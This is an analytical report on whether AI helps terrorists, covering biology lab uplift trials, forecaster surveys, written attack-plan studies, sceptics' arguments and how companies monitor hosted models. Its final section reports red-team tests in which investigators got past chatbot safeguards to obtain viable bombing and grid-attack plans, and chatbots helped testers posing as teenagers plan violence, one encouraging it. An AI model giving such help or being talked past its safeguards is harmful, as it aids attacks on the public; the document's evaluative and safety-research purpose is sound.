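The Active Site trial supports this only in part. The team had expected growing human cells to be especially hard for beginners, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people can learn a good deal of hands-on skill from video. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest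 route to biological harm needs only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on attackers' inexperience for protection. Basic skills may still be hard to combine, since most of the people who could grow cells did not complete the other two core tasks.

Another explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. The AI group did slightly worse at assembling DNA, where success depended heavily on choosing the right materials, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, a US research organisation. They also found a lot of incorrect advice, and conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

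It matters which explanation is right, because a better chatbot would not help beginners much if they failed for lack of manual skill, but it might if they failed because the chatbot misled them.

People also have to know how to use the models. A beginner may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although models can use photographs to suggest what has gone wrong. The AI group's belief that AI was helping them fell over the eight weeks, while the group without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped. But participants who used AI more did not succeed more often at growing cells.

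All three explanations are probably partly right. They could weaken at different speeds as models make fewer mistakes, people get used to working with them, and machines take over some of the handwork. In an experiment in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI in biology, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. An attacker with such a robot would need less manual skill, but would first have to get access to one.

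### What forecasters expected

The laboratory result surprised people who had thought about the subject for years. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Completed the core tasks without AI | Completed the core tasks with AI |
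|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, perhaps because specialists forget how hard their work is for a beginner. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain.

The trial refuted the forecasts of how many people would succeed much more clearly than the forecasts of how much AI would help. If the forecast of 27 percent had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The forecast rise from 12 to 27 percent is a 2.25-fold increase, which is still inside the trial's interval. A forecaster who expected AI to double a beginner's chances could reasonably still believe that, while accepting that those chances are small even with AI.

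That may be why forecasters changed their views on the wider danger only a little. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3 percent chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. That estimate includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Three months later, after learning the results, 26 of the 65 who replied again had lowered their estimate, 30 had not changed it and nine had raised it. The new median was 0.2 percent.

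Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how they would respond if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 percent, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double it. That seems sensible, since a real attacker also has to obtain materials, avoid detection and release the pathogen, and many outbreaks would not involve a beginner.

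### Help for people who already have training

Many biosecurity researchers think trials that use beginners test the wrong people. A trained biologist knows what to ask, can spot a wrong answer and already has the manual skills. AI might help such a person solve the one problem outside their speciality, whereas a beginner faces dozens at once. Past attacks give some support to this view. Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

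The reply is that beginners are far more numerous. Suppose a country has 300 million people with no training in biology and 300,000 with it, and one person in a million would attempt a biological attack if it seemed feasible. That gives 300 potential attackers without training and, on average, 0.3 with it. The trained attackers would need to be a thousand times more likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same danger. They could well be, as long as a beginner's chance of success is close to zero, but if AI raised that chance even slightly, the number of beginners would start to matter. People with a first degree in biology fall between the two groups and may deserve the most attention.

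Like the soldier in Las Vegas, an expert who could have carried out an attack anyway gains little from AI. Even professional scientists, who use AI heavily, seem to get less help from it in the laboratory than at their desks, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

The direct evidence on trained people comes from written work. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates wrote better virology answers and plans with its models than with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. Laboratory trials with experts would be harder to run. A member of the Active Site team, writing for the AI research group METR, explains that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that nobody has settled how to score original research. The trial of beginners cost $1.9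 million and took four people more than a year, and the same writer warns that it directly tested only one kind of threat.

AI would probably help trained users before untrained ones, so a government that waited for beginners to succeed in a trial could act late. But it would also be a mistake to treat any help to experts as a sign of danger, because most of those experts are using AI to study disease.

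### Written attack plans and the dispute at RAND

In other experiments, people write an attack plan and experts grade it. An early one, published by RAND in 2024, compared 15 teams planning a biological attack, some with AI and some with only the internet. It found that AI did not measurably make the plans more workable. The difference had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up 64 percent of the time if AI made no difference. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also used models from the summer of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

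In 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey challenged this reassuring picture in a paper that RAND itself published. They argued that safety tests give too much weight to tacit knowledge. They said that written accounts can convey more skill than people assume, and that amateurs have done difficult technical work without a teacher, such as the Norwegian extremist who made his own explosives for his 2011 attacks. They also reported that 2024 models could accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from made-to-order DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares this finding with the much weaker results from the laboratory.

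The two RAND papers disagree about the danger, but they tested different things. The 2024 study compared plans made by people with and without AI and found no difference. Brent and McKelvey judged whether the models' advice was right. They had no internet-only group, and no beginner followed the advice in a laboratory. Correct advice is necessary for uplift, but it doesn't show that a person could follow it or couldn't have found it elsewhere. Their case against tacit knowledge as a barrier is better evidence that relying on that barrier is risky than it is of how much AI adds.

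A much larger study of written plans, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), tested an Amazon model before its release. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some worked with the model from the start, some had only the internet, and others wrote a plan with the internet and then revised it with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

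Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for counting a gain as material. The gain had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Only the radiological plans met the standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four. The standard reduces the risk of false alarms but excludes smaller gains. In the chemical scenarios, for instance, revised plans improved in practical matters such as avoiding detection, but not by enough to meet the standard.

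The specialists rated some of the model's instruction as expert-level in every field, from 19 percent of cases in biology to 69 percent in chemistry. Yet people's plans were materially better in only one of the four fields, the radiological one. Testing only the quality of the model's answers would therefore have led to a more alarming conclusion than testing what people did with them. Amazon added training and filters to address the radiological result, and says a repeat test found no material uplift. As with RAND's study, nobody carried out a plan, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

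### How far do results from mid-2025 carry over?

According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was still running. The models available now are far stronger. The analysis that SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026 still relied on conversations from summer 2025, because a laboratory trial takes much longer to run than developers take to replace a model.

Some of the trial's findings should last. The success rate of beginners without AI does not depend on which model is newest, so later trials can use it as a baseline. The tasks have not become easier for beginners either. But the estimate of what AI adds applies to the models that participants used, and newer models can correct the kind of mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found. In their comparison, 2026 models gave more accurate advice, including on choices about DNA that the older models got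 wrong.

AI now gives better advice, but its judgement in the laboratory is still some way from good. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria drawn from the scientists' own decisions. They often did much better with a one-sentence hint, which suggests that they had the knowledge but failed to apply it. The test has only 20 tasks, all from drug discovery and genomics. It also compares AI with experts, whereas uplift depends on whether AI does better than a beginner with a search engine. AI that makes many mistakes could still greatly help someone who would make more without it.

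The forecasters expected slow progress. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. These predictions could easily be too low, because most of the forecasters had just learned that AI did worse than they expected, and AI has often improved on biology tests faster than people predicted. AI probably helps beginners in the laboratory more now than it did in 2025, but the published trials don't measure how much more.

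### The missing trials of conventional attacks

None of these experiments tested whether AI helps someone build a bomb, arm a drone or plan a shooting, so the evidence is thinnest for the attacks terrorists carry out most often. Harmless stand-ins are harder to find for explosives than for viruses, and AI developers have focused their testing on weapons that could kill thousands. Researchers could still compare written plans for conventional attacks, as Gupta and colleagues did for CBRN weapons, or test parts of the work such as repairing equipment.

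A control group would be just as useful here. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that drug cartels' drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November 2022, so chatbots can explain almost none of that rise. If the rise had begun two years later, many people would have attributed it to AI.

Even a good trial would measure AI's effect on the chance of success but not on how many people try, because researchers tell volunteers what to attempt. In the Active Site trial, volunteers with AI were more likely to start the tasks, which hints that a helpful chatbot makes hard things feel possible. Finding out whether it does the same for someone thinking about violence would take other kinds of research.

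## Why do some experts say AI changes little?

Many of the experts who doubt that AI has transformed terrorism have spent their careers studying terrorists. They have seen armed groups ignore some inventions and adopt others, and they expect AI to follow the same pattern.

Someone who says that AI changes little could mean that it hasn't changed the threat so far, that it helps terrorists do familiar things faster or better without giving them new kinds of attack, or that it will never change the threat. The last claim is much bolder, and none of the main sceptics makes it.

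The Coventry researchers Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin think AI has changed little so far and that terrorists mostly gain efficiency from it. Byman and Subrahmanian predict in their CSIS brief that efficiency will be the main gain. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, published in spring 2026, Broekaert and Clarke judge that AI has so far extended what Islamic State and its supporters were already doing, but that it makes the worst cases worse. Jonathan Hall, a barrister who reviewed terrorism laws for the UK government until November 2026, expected gains to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

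These views are not fully independent. For example, Byman and Subrahmanian support theirs partly by quoting the Coventry researchers' remark that speculation about worst cases often shapes the debate.

### What a tool lets a terrorist do

Glazzard and colleagues set out the fullest version of the argument in May 2026. They start from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment lets an animal do. A tree, for example, can offer food, a lookout or an escape from predators. Tools have affordances too, and terrorists often find ones the makers never intended. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA discovered that a cheap Swiss timer, sold to remind drivers when their parking would run out, was useful in bombs.

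A tool can also seem to offer something it does not, which design theorists call a false affordance. A chatbot that confidently gives wrong advice would be an example. So a list of what terrorists could do with AI is not by itself a forecast of what they will do.

To narrow the list, Glazzard and colleagues used two accounts of what makes a technology attractive to violent people. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman list nine properties. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin lists ten, such as being cheap, simple to use, easy to hide and on general sale. Glazzard and colleagues sorted all 19 under three headings and assessed generative AI on each.

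- **Capability** is what the tool can do. AI speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but the researchers found little evidence of anyone getting from a chatbot's answer to a previously unknown method of attack.
- **Availability** is how easily terrorists can get the tool and use it. AI does very well here, since it is cheap or free and needs little training. The exception is places with poor internet access, such as Chad, where only 13 percent of people were online in 2025.
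- **Effect** is what the tool achieves, physically and in people's minds. This is where the researchers are most doubtful. People filter messages through their existing beliefs and their friends, and ignore most of what they see. When everyone can produce endless content, attention becomes scarcer for terrorists too.

The headings are useful because they separate what a tool can do from what it achieves. But they don't show how to combine the results, and Glazzard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested either of the original lists against evidence. The point about internet access is also weaker than it looks, because a group may need only a few members with a connection. Boko Haram, in neighbouring Nigeria, set up specialist units to consult chatbots for everyone else.

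The sceptics disagree with each other about persuasion. Glazzard and colleagues think fears about microtargeting, or tailoring messages to very small groups, have proved "drastically overblown". Broekaert and Clarke think studies have shown that AI makes political microtargeting effective and easy to scale up. The research each side cites dates from 2024 or earlier, so it can't settle what current models can do.

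### Why terrorists stick to what works

These experts argue partly from history that terrorists adopt new ways of communicating quickly but are slow to change their weapons. Terrorists were early users of mass-circulation newspapers, television and social media, but they mostly carry out attacks with what is cheap and at hand.

Byman and Subrahmanian explain that a terrorist group has little money and few specialists, and that a failed experiment with a new weapon can kill its members, expose its network or provoke retaliation. Testing the weapon also gives the police more chances to notice the group. Guns and ordinary bombs already frighten people, so a group has little reason to risk trying something else. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attacks.

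They also point out that many attacks fail because the attacker panics, lacks experience or gets the logistics wrong, and that a chatbot's advice does not remove those problems. They therefore expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" rather than a wave of sophisticated attacks.

Broekaert and Clarke's account of the battle for Mosul supports the idea that skill depends on people's experience. Through years of trial and error, Islamic State had become very good at building vehicle bombs. The bombs got worse towards the end of the battle in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers who made them had died. If written instructions had been enough, the group could have replaced its engineers more easily.

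But terrorists may have avoided complicated weapons because they lacked expertise. If so, AI could change their choice by making expertise easier to get, even if they still preferred cheap and easy methods. The Coventry researchers themselves trace modern terrorism partly to a similar change, the invention of dynamite in 1867, which put a powerful new explosive within reach of small groups.

How much this objection matters depends on why terrorists held back. AI could make information easier to find. It does much less to help a group obtain materials or test a weapon unnoticed, and nothing to reduce the group's fear of disgusting its own supporters. Someone who thinks lack of knowledge was the main obstacle should therefore expect more change than someone who thinks it was one obstacle among many. The laboratory trials suggest that it was one among many for biological weapons, at least for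 beginners using the models of 2025.

### How groups learn

Broekaert and Clarke base their case less on terrorists' caution than on research into how terrorists adopt technology. Cronin's list describes which technologies will appeal to them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, adds that a group's ability to change and its links to other groups affect whether it takes up a new method. Other researchers stress practice. Brian Jackson argues that a group needs tacit knowledge as well as manuals, and Michael Kenney argues that "learning by doing" is far more useful to terrorists than abstract technical knowledge.

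Adoption then tends to go through four phases. Early attempts go badly. The group tries again as its members gain experience and companies improve the product. At some point, effective use rises sharply. Finally, governments respond and the two sides adapt to each other.

This model predicts clumsy early use, so people should be cautious about treating such use as proof that AI is harmless. But the model doesn't show that a breakthrough will follow. Broekaert and Clarke mention earlier assessments of virtual and augmented reality that misjudged how Islamic State adopts technology. The model would also be very hard to disprove if it treated every failure as a step towards success.

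Islamic State's supporters also tend to experiment first, and the organisation gives its approval later. Supporters began making images with generative AI in about 2023. After the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, one of them circulated a video of an AI-generated newsreader announcing the news. Other supporters objected to using a tool trained on unbelievers' data. In later videos, supporters blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on depicting living beings.

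By June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch was telling readers that using AI was a religious duty for every Muslim. The publisher soon retracted that ruling, perhaps because rival jihadists had mocked it, but left the rest of the article up. The remaining advice was fairly harmless, and a follow-up suggested asking a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business.

This history supports the sceptics' claim that a group can lose some legitimacy by using AI. It also shows that a group can overcome the problem quickly, since the call to use AI came about 15 months after the argument about the newsreader. The magazine did not discuss using AI to plan attacks, but supporters did in the group's chatrooms. Broekaert and Clarke saw them asking about explosives and computer code, but could not tell whether anyone had succeeded.

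The two analysts have become more restrained. In a 2024 article for ICCT, written with Priyank Mathur, they said that AI combined with other technologies "could dramatically alter how terror attacks are plotted and executed". Two years later they said that AI had so far mostly sped up existing work. This doesn't contradict their earlier statement, which was about what could happen.

### The alarms that came to nothing

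Glazzard and colleagues compare the worry about AI with two earlier ones. In the 1990s and early 2000s, al-Qaeda put substantial resources into chemical and biological weapons, and Western leaders feared it would use them. That fear helped Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, make the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Al-Qaeda has yet to show a serious, working capability of this kind.

The next fear was cyberterrorism. In 2009 President Obama warned of attacks launched from "a few key strokes on the computer". According to the Coventry researchers, nobody since then has been able to attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation with confidence. During the same period, terrorists killed people with knives and vehicles. The forecasts that proved accurate came from researchers who had worried about livestreaming, another communication technology.

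These examples are a good reason to distrust forecasts that rest only on imagination. But they have some weaknesses as a guide to AI, most obviously that they were chosen because they were false alarms. Drones are a counterexample. Broekaert and Clarke quote the terrorism analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admitted that he and many colleagues had dismissed early warnings about terrorists using drones. They had pictured large military drones, which American aircraft would easily shoot down, but Islamic State adapted small ones.

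Precautions may also have helped to keep the earlier fears from coming true. If intelligence agencies disrupted al-Qaeda's weapons programmes, that partly explains why there was no attack. The cyberterrorism example may be going out of date faster than the weapons example. Terrorist groups have probably lacked skilled hackers, and AI can do much of a hacker's work, but it can't collect materials or run a laboratory for them.

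The evidence also differs. People who warned about cyberterrorism could point to terrorists' stated wishes but not to destructive attacks, whereas police and researchers have found terrorists using AI to prepare violence. The concern about AI therefore rests on more than speculation, though these cases don't prove that AI made the violence worse.

### What can the lack of attacks tell us?

Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, wrote that terrorists will exploit generative AI. But according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*, he also said that "the absence of GenAI-enabled attacks could suggest the whole issue is overblown".

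Hall was discussing whether Parliament should change the law, and he saw no basis for extending it to "purely theoretical" uses. He worried most about chatbots that radicalise lonely people. He knew of one case close to terrorism: Jaswant Singh Chail had talked to a chatbot "girlfriend" about killing Queen Elizabeth before police arrested him with a crossbow at Windsor Castle in 2021. Hall found little evidence that such cases already required new laws, but thought preparing for them early might have some benefit.

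Because of that mixture, people have interpreted Hall differently. Computer Weekly put "purely theoretical" in its headline, while Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, thought Hall set the tone early by citing *The Coming Wave*, a book co-written by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman.

Hall's report came out in July 2025, but he usually gives the Home Secretary a draft in November. So he probably wrote about the absence of attacks before most or all of the plots that ICCT has counted since the start of 2025.

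There is no clear sign that he has changed his mind. Hall (2026) does not withdraw the judgement in the opening chapters of *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*. He writes that the role of online and frontier technologies "cannot be understated" (presumably meaning "overstated"), and he planned to devote his final report to the digital side of terrorism. That puts more emphasis on technology in general, but it isn't a finding that AI has made attacks worse. In November 2026 the government appointed Rupert Jones to succeed him (Home Office, *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed*, 2026).

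An absence of attacks is weaker evidence that AI changes little if attacks were already rare. In the invented country from earlier, somebody attempts a biological attack once every fifty years on average. ChatGPT has been available for about four years. If AI had no effect, the chance of seeing no attempt in that time would be about 92 percent. If AI had doubled the rate, the chance would still be 85 percent. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that AI had doubled the rate should lower that only to 48 percent after four years without an attempt. Even if AI had made attempts ten times as common, the chance of seeing none would be 45 percent.

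Conventional attacks provide clearer evidence. The same country sees 20 attempts a year, so people would soon notice if AI had doubled the number, but they might not notice a rise from 20 to 22. Over four years, that rise would add eight attempts to an expected 80, and a total of that size often varies by about nine through chance. The record can therefore rule out a very large effect on common attacks, but not a small effect on them or a large effect on rare attacks.

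Counts of known plots are also incomplete, and Broekaert and Clarke think the small number reflects "the limits of our visibility".

### The costs of exaggerating

Exaggerating a danger can do harm even if the danger is real. Glazzard and colleagues emphasise that governments have limited money and, above all, limited attention. When officials spend time on AI-enabled terrorism, they have less for other counterterrorism work and for dealing with AI-aided hacking by hostile states and criminals, which the researchers consider potentially a much greater risk.

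They also fear what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. The more often people hear about a danger, the more plausible they find it and the more they talk about it, which makes it seem more plausible still. Politicians then feel pressure to act, and may act badly. The Coventry researchers suggest that a more sober view of terrorists' abilities might have led to more caution over Iraq.

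A cascade can explain how an exaggerated belief spreads, but it can't show whether a particular belief is exaggerated. The Iraq comparison is also more useful for choosing a response than for estimating a risk. Testing an AI model before release is a far smaller commitment than invading a country, so a government that overestimated the danger would waste far less by testing. Glazzard and colleagues don't estimate how much the world spends on countering AI-enabled terrorism or what it gives up as a result, so their argument shows that exaggeration does harm, but not that the present level of concern is too high.

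Alice Martini (2026), in *The inescapable future of AI-enabled security*, makes the more political argument that official accounts of the threat help to justify surveillance. Martini studied two reports from 2021 by the UN's counterterrorism centre and its crime research institute. The UN authors acknowledged that they had no concrete evidence that terrorists intended to use AI, but thought it "prudent to assume" that terrorists knew about it. Of the 27 experts they asked about malicious use, 44 percent called it "very likely", 56 percent "somewhat likely" and none "unlikely". The experts also rated the likelihood of three fictional attacks, with results between 2.8 and 3.8 out of 5.

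Martini argues that such numbers make guesses look like measurements, and that the imagined threat then gives police a reason to adopt AI themselves, including software that tries to predict terrorist activity. The UN authors discussed privacy and discrimination, but Martini argues that they treated these as technical problems for experts to manage rather than as reasons a society might refuse the technology.

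Martini examines how the UN authors wrote and reasoned. This can't establish that any government expanded surveillance because of them, or that the threat was imaginary. Terrorists have taken up AI since 2021, as the UN authors expected, but that is not evidence that prediction software can find terrorists, which police would need to show separately.

People who take the threat more seriously share some of this concern. Byman and Subrahmanian warn that officials may trust a computer's risk score too much, and that surveillance built to fight terrorism could grow into wider political control. As an example of how exceptional laws spread, Hall cites a bill that Parliament was considering when he wrote his 2026 report. It adapted the offence of possessing material useful to a terrorist for use against organised immigration crime.

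### The evidence since May 2026

Glazzard and colleagues wrote before some of the most relevant evidence came out. In a note, they cited Thomas Hegghammer, a leading scholar of jihadism, as observing that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, apparently because they had no operational need for it. Juelich's study of Boko Haram came out on 10 July, according to Ingram's *The handler was the app*. Her interviewees said the jihadist movement had been using chatbots in its operations for years.

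One story from the study gives some support to both sides. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that fighters used AI to help them copy motorcycle jumps from a film, so that they could cross the army's trenches. The tactic was low-tech, and eighteen men died in training while eight made the jump. But by Ingram's account, the group then took the base.

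Other recent evidence is also more about the use of AI than its effect on attacks. Tech Against Terrorism got usable information from 32 percent of more than 2,300 requests to 27 models, according to DW. LADbible's *MI5 Chief warns of growing terror AI threat* (2026) reports that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October that terrorists had tried to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. Neither report shows how many attacks would have failed without AI.

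So it is no longer true that terrorists hardly use AI for operations, but the claim that AI has not changed the kinds of attack they carry out has held up much better. Juelich herself says that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", though she takes it as a warning about chemical and biological weapons.

But a group can become much more dangerous without inventing anything. If ISWAP's former members are right that AI helped it arm drones, the group gained a weapon that others already had. The Coventry researchers ask both whether AI alters the nature of terrorism and whether it makes terrorists significantly more capable. Armed drones would not alter the nature of terrorism, but they could make ISWAP significantly more capable. Byman and Subrahmanian recognise that small improvements matter when a capable group already carries out many attacks. For example, a group that kills 500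 people a year would kill 50 more if it became 10 percent deadlier.

The sceptics' assessment of AI is also becoming outdated. Glazzard and colleagues took the phrase "low-stakes, low-impact", which they apply to terrorists' AI projects, from a July 2024 report, and they cited a survey from the same year to support their point that chatbots invent facts. Models have improved greatly since then. Terrorists' reasons for preferring simple weapons have changed much less, so the historical argument is more durable than the technical one.

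That history is most informative about attacks terrorists have carried out many times. They have seldom tried to make biological weapons, so the uplift trials are a better guide to those.

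## Can companies stop terrorists by monitoring the models they host?

A company that hosts a model can refuse a terrorist's request, close his account and tell the police about him. It can do none of this if he runs a model on his own computer, which is the main reason some people want the most capable models released only as hosted services. The evidence so far suggests that monitoring can stop careless users and slow down persistent ones, but a skilled and persistent user can still get a workable plan.

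### From refusal to referral

Companies combine several measures, and each is meant to deal with some of the people the others miss. In rough order, they work like this:

1. The model refuses. Developers train it on dangerous requests until it usually declines them.
2. Filters check the conversation. These are separate AI systems that score what the user types and what the model writes, and they can stop an answer halfway. Someone who talks the model round still has to get past them.
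3. The company reviews the account. A question about when a stadium empties means more if the same person has been asking about explosives, so software looks for patterns across conversations and staff read the most worrying ones.
4. The company restricts or bans the account.
5. For sensitive uses, the company checks who the user is. A vaccine researcher might get fuller answers about viruses after proving her identity and her employer's, while everyone else gets a more cautious version.
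6. The company warns other companies, so that a banned user can't simply move to a competitor.
7. The company tells the police.

The later steps matter because refusals and filters sometimes fail. Suppose they stop 95 percent of a plotter's attempts, and each attempt is independent. With 20 attempts, he has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the company bans him after three, his chance falls to 14 percent. But if he can open five accounts in turn, he gets 15 attempts and a 54 percent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from refusals and some questions may never get an answer. Even so, the same filter protects much better if the company notices who keeps asking and can recognise him when he comes back.

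In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened these measures as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. The stricter protections included filters that checked conversations in real time for help with such weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent.

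Waiting for proof would have taken a long time. When Anthropic made its decision, the Active Site trial of beginners in a laboratory had not begun, and its results, which came out nine months later, were too imprecise to settle the question. Acting early required some extra computing, and the filters blocked some harmless biology questions by mistake.

Those extra filters covered only CBRN weapons. Companies also forbid help with ordinary terrorism, but they seem to test for it less thoroughly. GNET compared several system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed extremism among the kinds of forbidden content it measured. Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentioned extremism as a scenario for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash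 had no similar language. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defined extremism in these cards, so it's hard for outsiders to know what they tested.

### What happened when testers posed as attackers

The GAO's covert tests are the toughest public check on the leading hosted models. In spring 2026, its investigators tested the four most used chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They asked two, chosen at random, for help planning a mass-casualty bombing and the other two for help planning an attack on the electrical grid.

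GAO reports that each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Both bombing plans included a specific building, date and time, and both grid plans identified particular substations. The investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, and concluded that it was viable. Safeguards responded in every test, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators always overcame them using common techniques.

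GAO published written comments from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), all four said they continually test their systems, use several layers of protection, and have improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Only repeating the tests could show whether those improvements would have stopped the investigators. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology audits, acknowledged the companies' assurances but concluded that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state.

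The investigators ran the test only once on each chatbot, so the results show that it is possible to get such a plan but not how often someone would succeed. Even if their methods worked only half the time, they would succeed with all four chatbots in about one of every 16 sets of tests. GAO also did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan, so readers cannot use the results to compare companies.

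Skilled investigators also differ from most attackers. They know the techniques, can ask an expert whether an answer is right, and are paid to keep trying. A teenager working alone might give up at the first refusal or miss a serious mistake. But a real attacker may have months instead of hours, and some get expert help. Boko Haram's foreign instructors, for instance, showed commanders how to deal with refusals.

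The biggest difference between investigators and plotters is probably that investigators don't risk arrest. They lose a little time if their account is suspended. A plotter whose account is suspended has left a record of his plans, perhaps with his name and payment details, with a company that might call the police. GAO's tests measured whether a model produced a plan, so they are better evidence about refusals and filters than about the chance of getting caught.

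Better filters alone are unlikely to stop terrorists from misusing the models companies host. GAO's *Malicious use of generative AI* cites findings by the US standards agency NIST and others that no AI system can be fully secured. The paper also says that generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones.

**A benchmark for terrorism.** Tech Against Terrorism tested many more models than GAO but put much less effort into each. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026) describes sending almost 2,500 requests to 27 models. Each request was a single question in English, with no second attempt after a refusal. About a third of the answers gave an attacker useful help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models fully refused 57 percent of the requests. In another 15 percent of cases, they started by refusing but then supplied the content.

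The testers used software to run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much the model's answers added. This makes the benchmark more informative than a count of alarming answers. But nobody tried to use the answers, so the benchmark compares texts rather than what people could do, which the laboratory trials measured.

The results are also weaker evidence about hosted services than the headline figure suggests. *Guardrails Under Test*, by Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reports that 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, including two whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Single questions also can't test whether a company would have noticed a pattern and banned the user. Claude and Abu Dhabi's Falcon3 ranked safest, followed closely by China's MiniMax.

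The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about getting firearms, improvised chemical weapons or knives. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, which includes avoiding detection. The low refusal rate for knives matters little, since a knife attacker hardly needs instructions. The low rates for guns and avoiding detection are more worrying, because guns are among terrorists' most common weapons and many plots fail because the police find out about them.

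The models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42 percent when the same requests came with a research purpose. Companies could narrow this gap by refusing such requests from everybody, but that would also shut out scholars, journalists and police officers who have good reasons to ask. Companies could instead check users' identities, so that they don't have to rely on the reasons users give.

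CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that an October update covered more than 130 models, and three in five of them failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. That standard is reasonable, since an attacker may need only one good answer, but it is strict enough that a model can fail while refusing nearly everything. If a model had a 1 percent chance of giving such an answer to each question, it would have an 87 percent chance of failing after 200 questions.

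The October update also included models whose safeguards had been removed. Anadolu Agency's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026) mistakenly applied the three-in-five figure to those models alone, whereas CBS reports it for all the models tested.

**Chatbots and violent teenagers.** The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test how chatbots respond to a child who seems to be planning violence. In late 2025, testers posing as 13-year-old boys tried ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings (*Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026), which summarizes the hundreds of tests, reports that eight of the ten gave practical help.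 Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, but only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence.

IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems, while Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models with better safety features. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, said it warned users that all conversations were fictional. That is a weak defence, because its chatbot was the only one that actively encouraged violence, and an angry teenager may take that encouragement seriously despite the warning.

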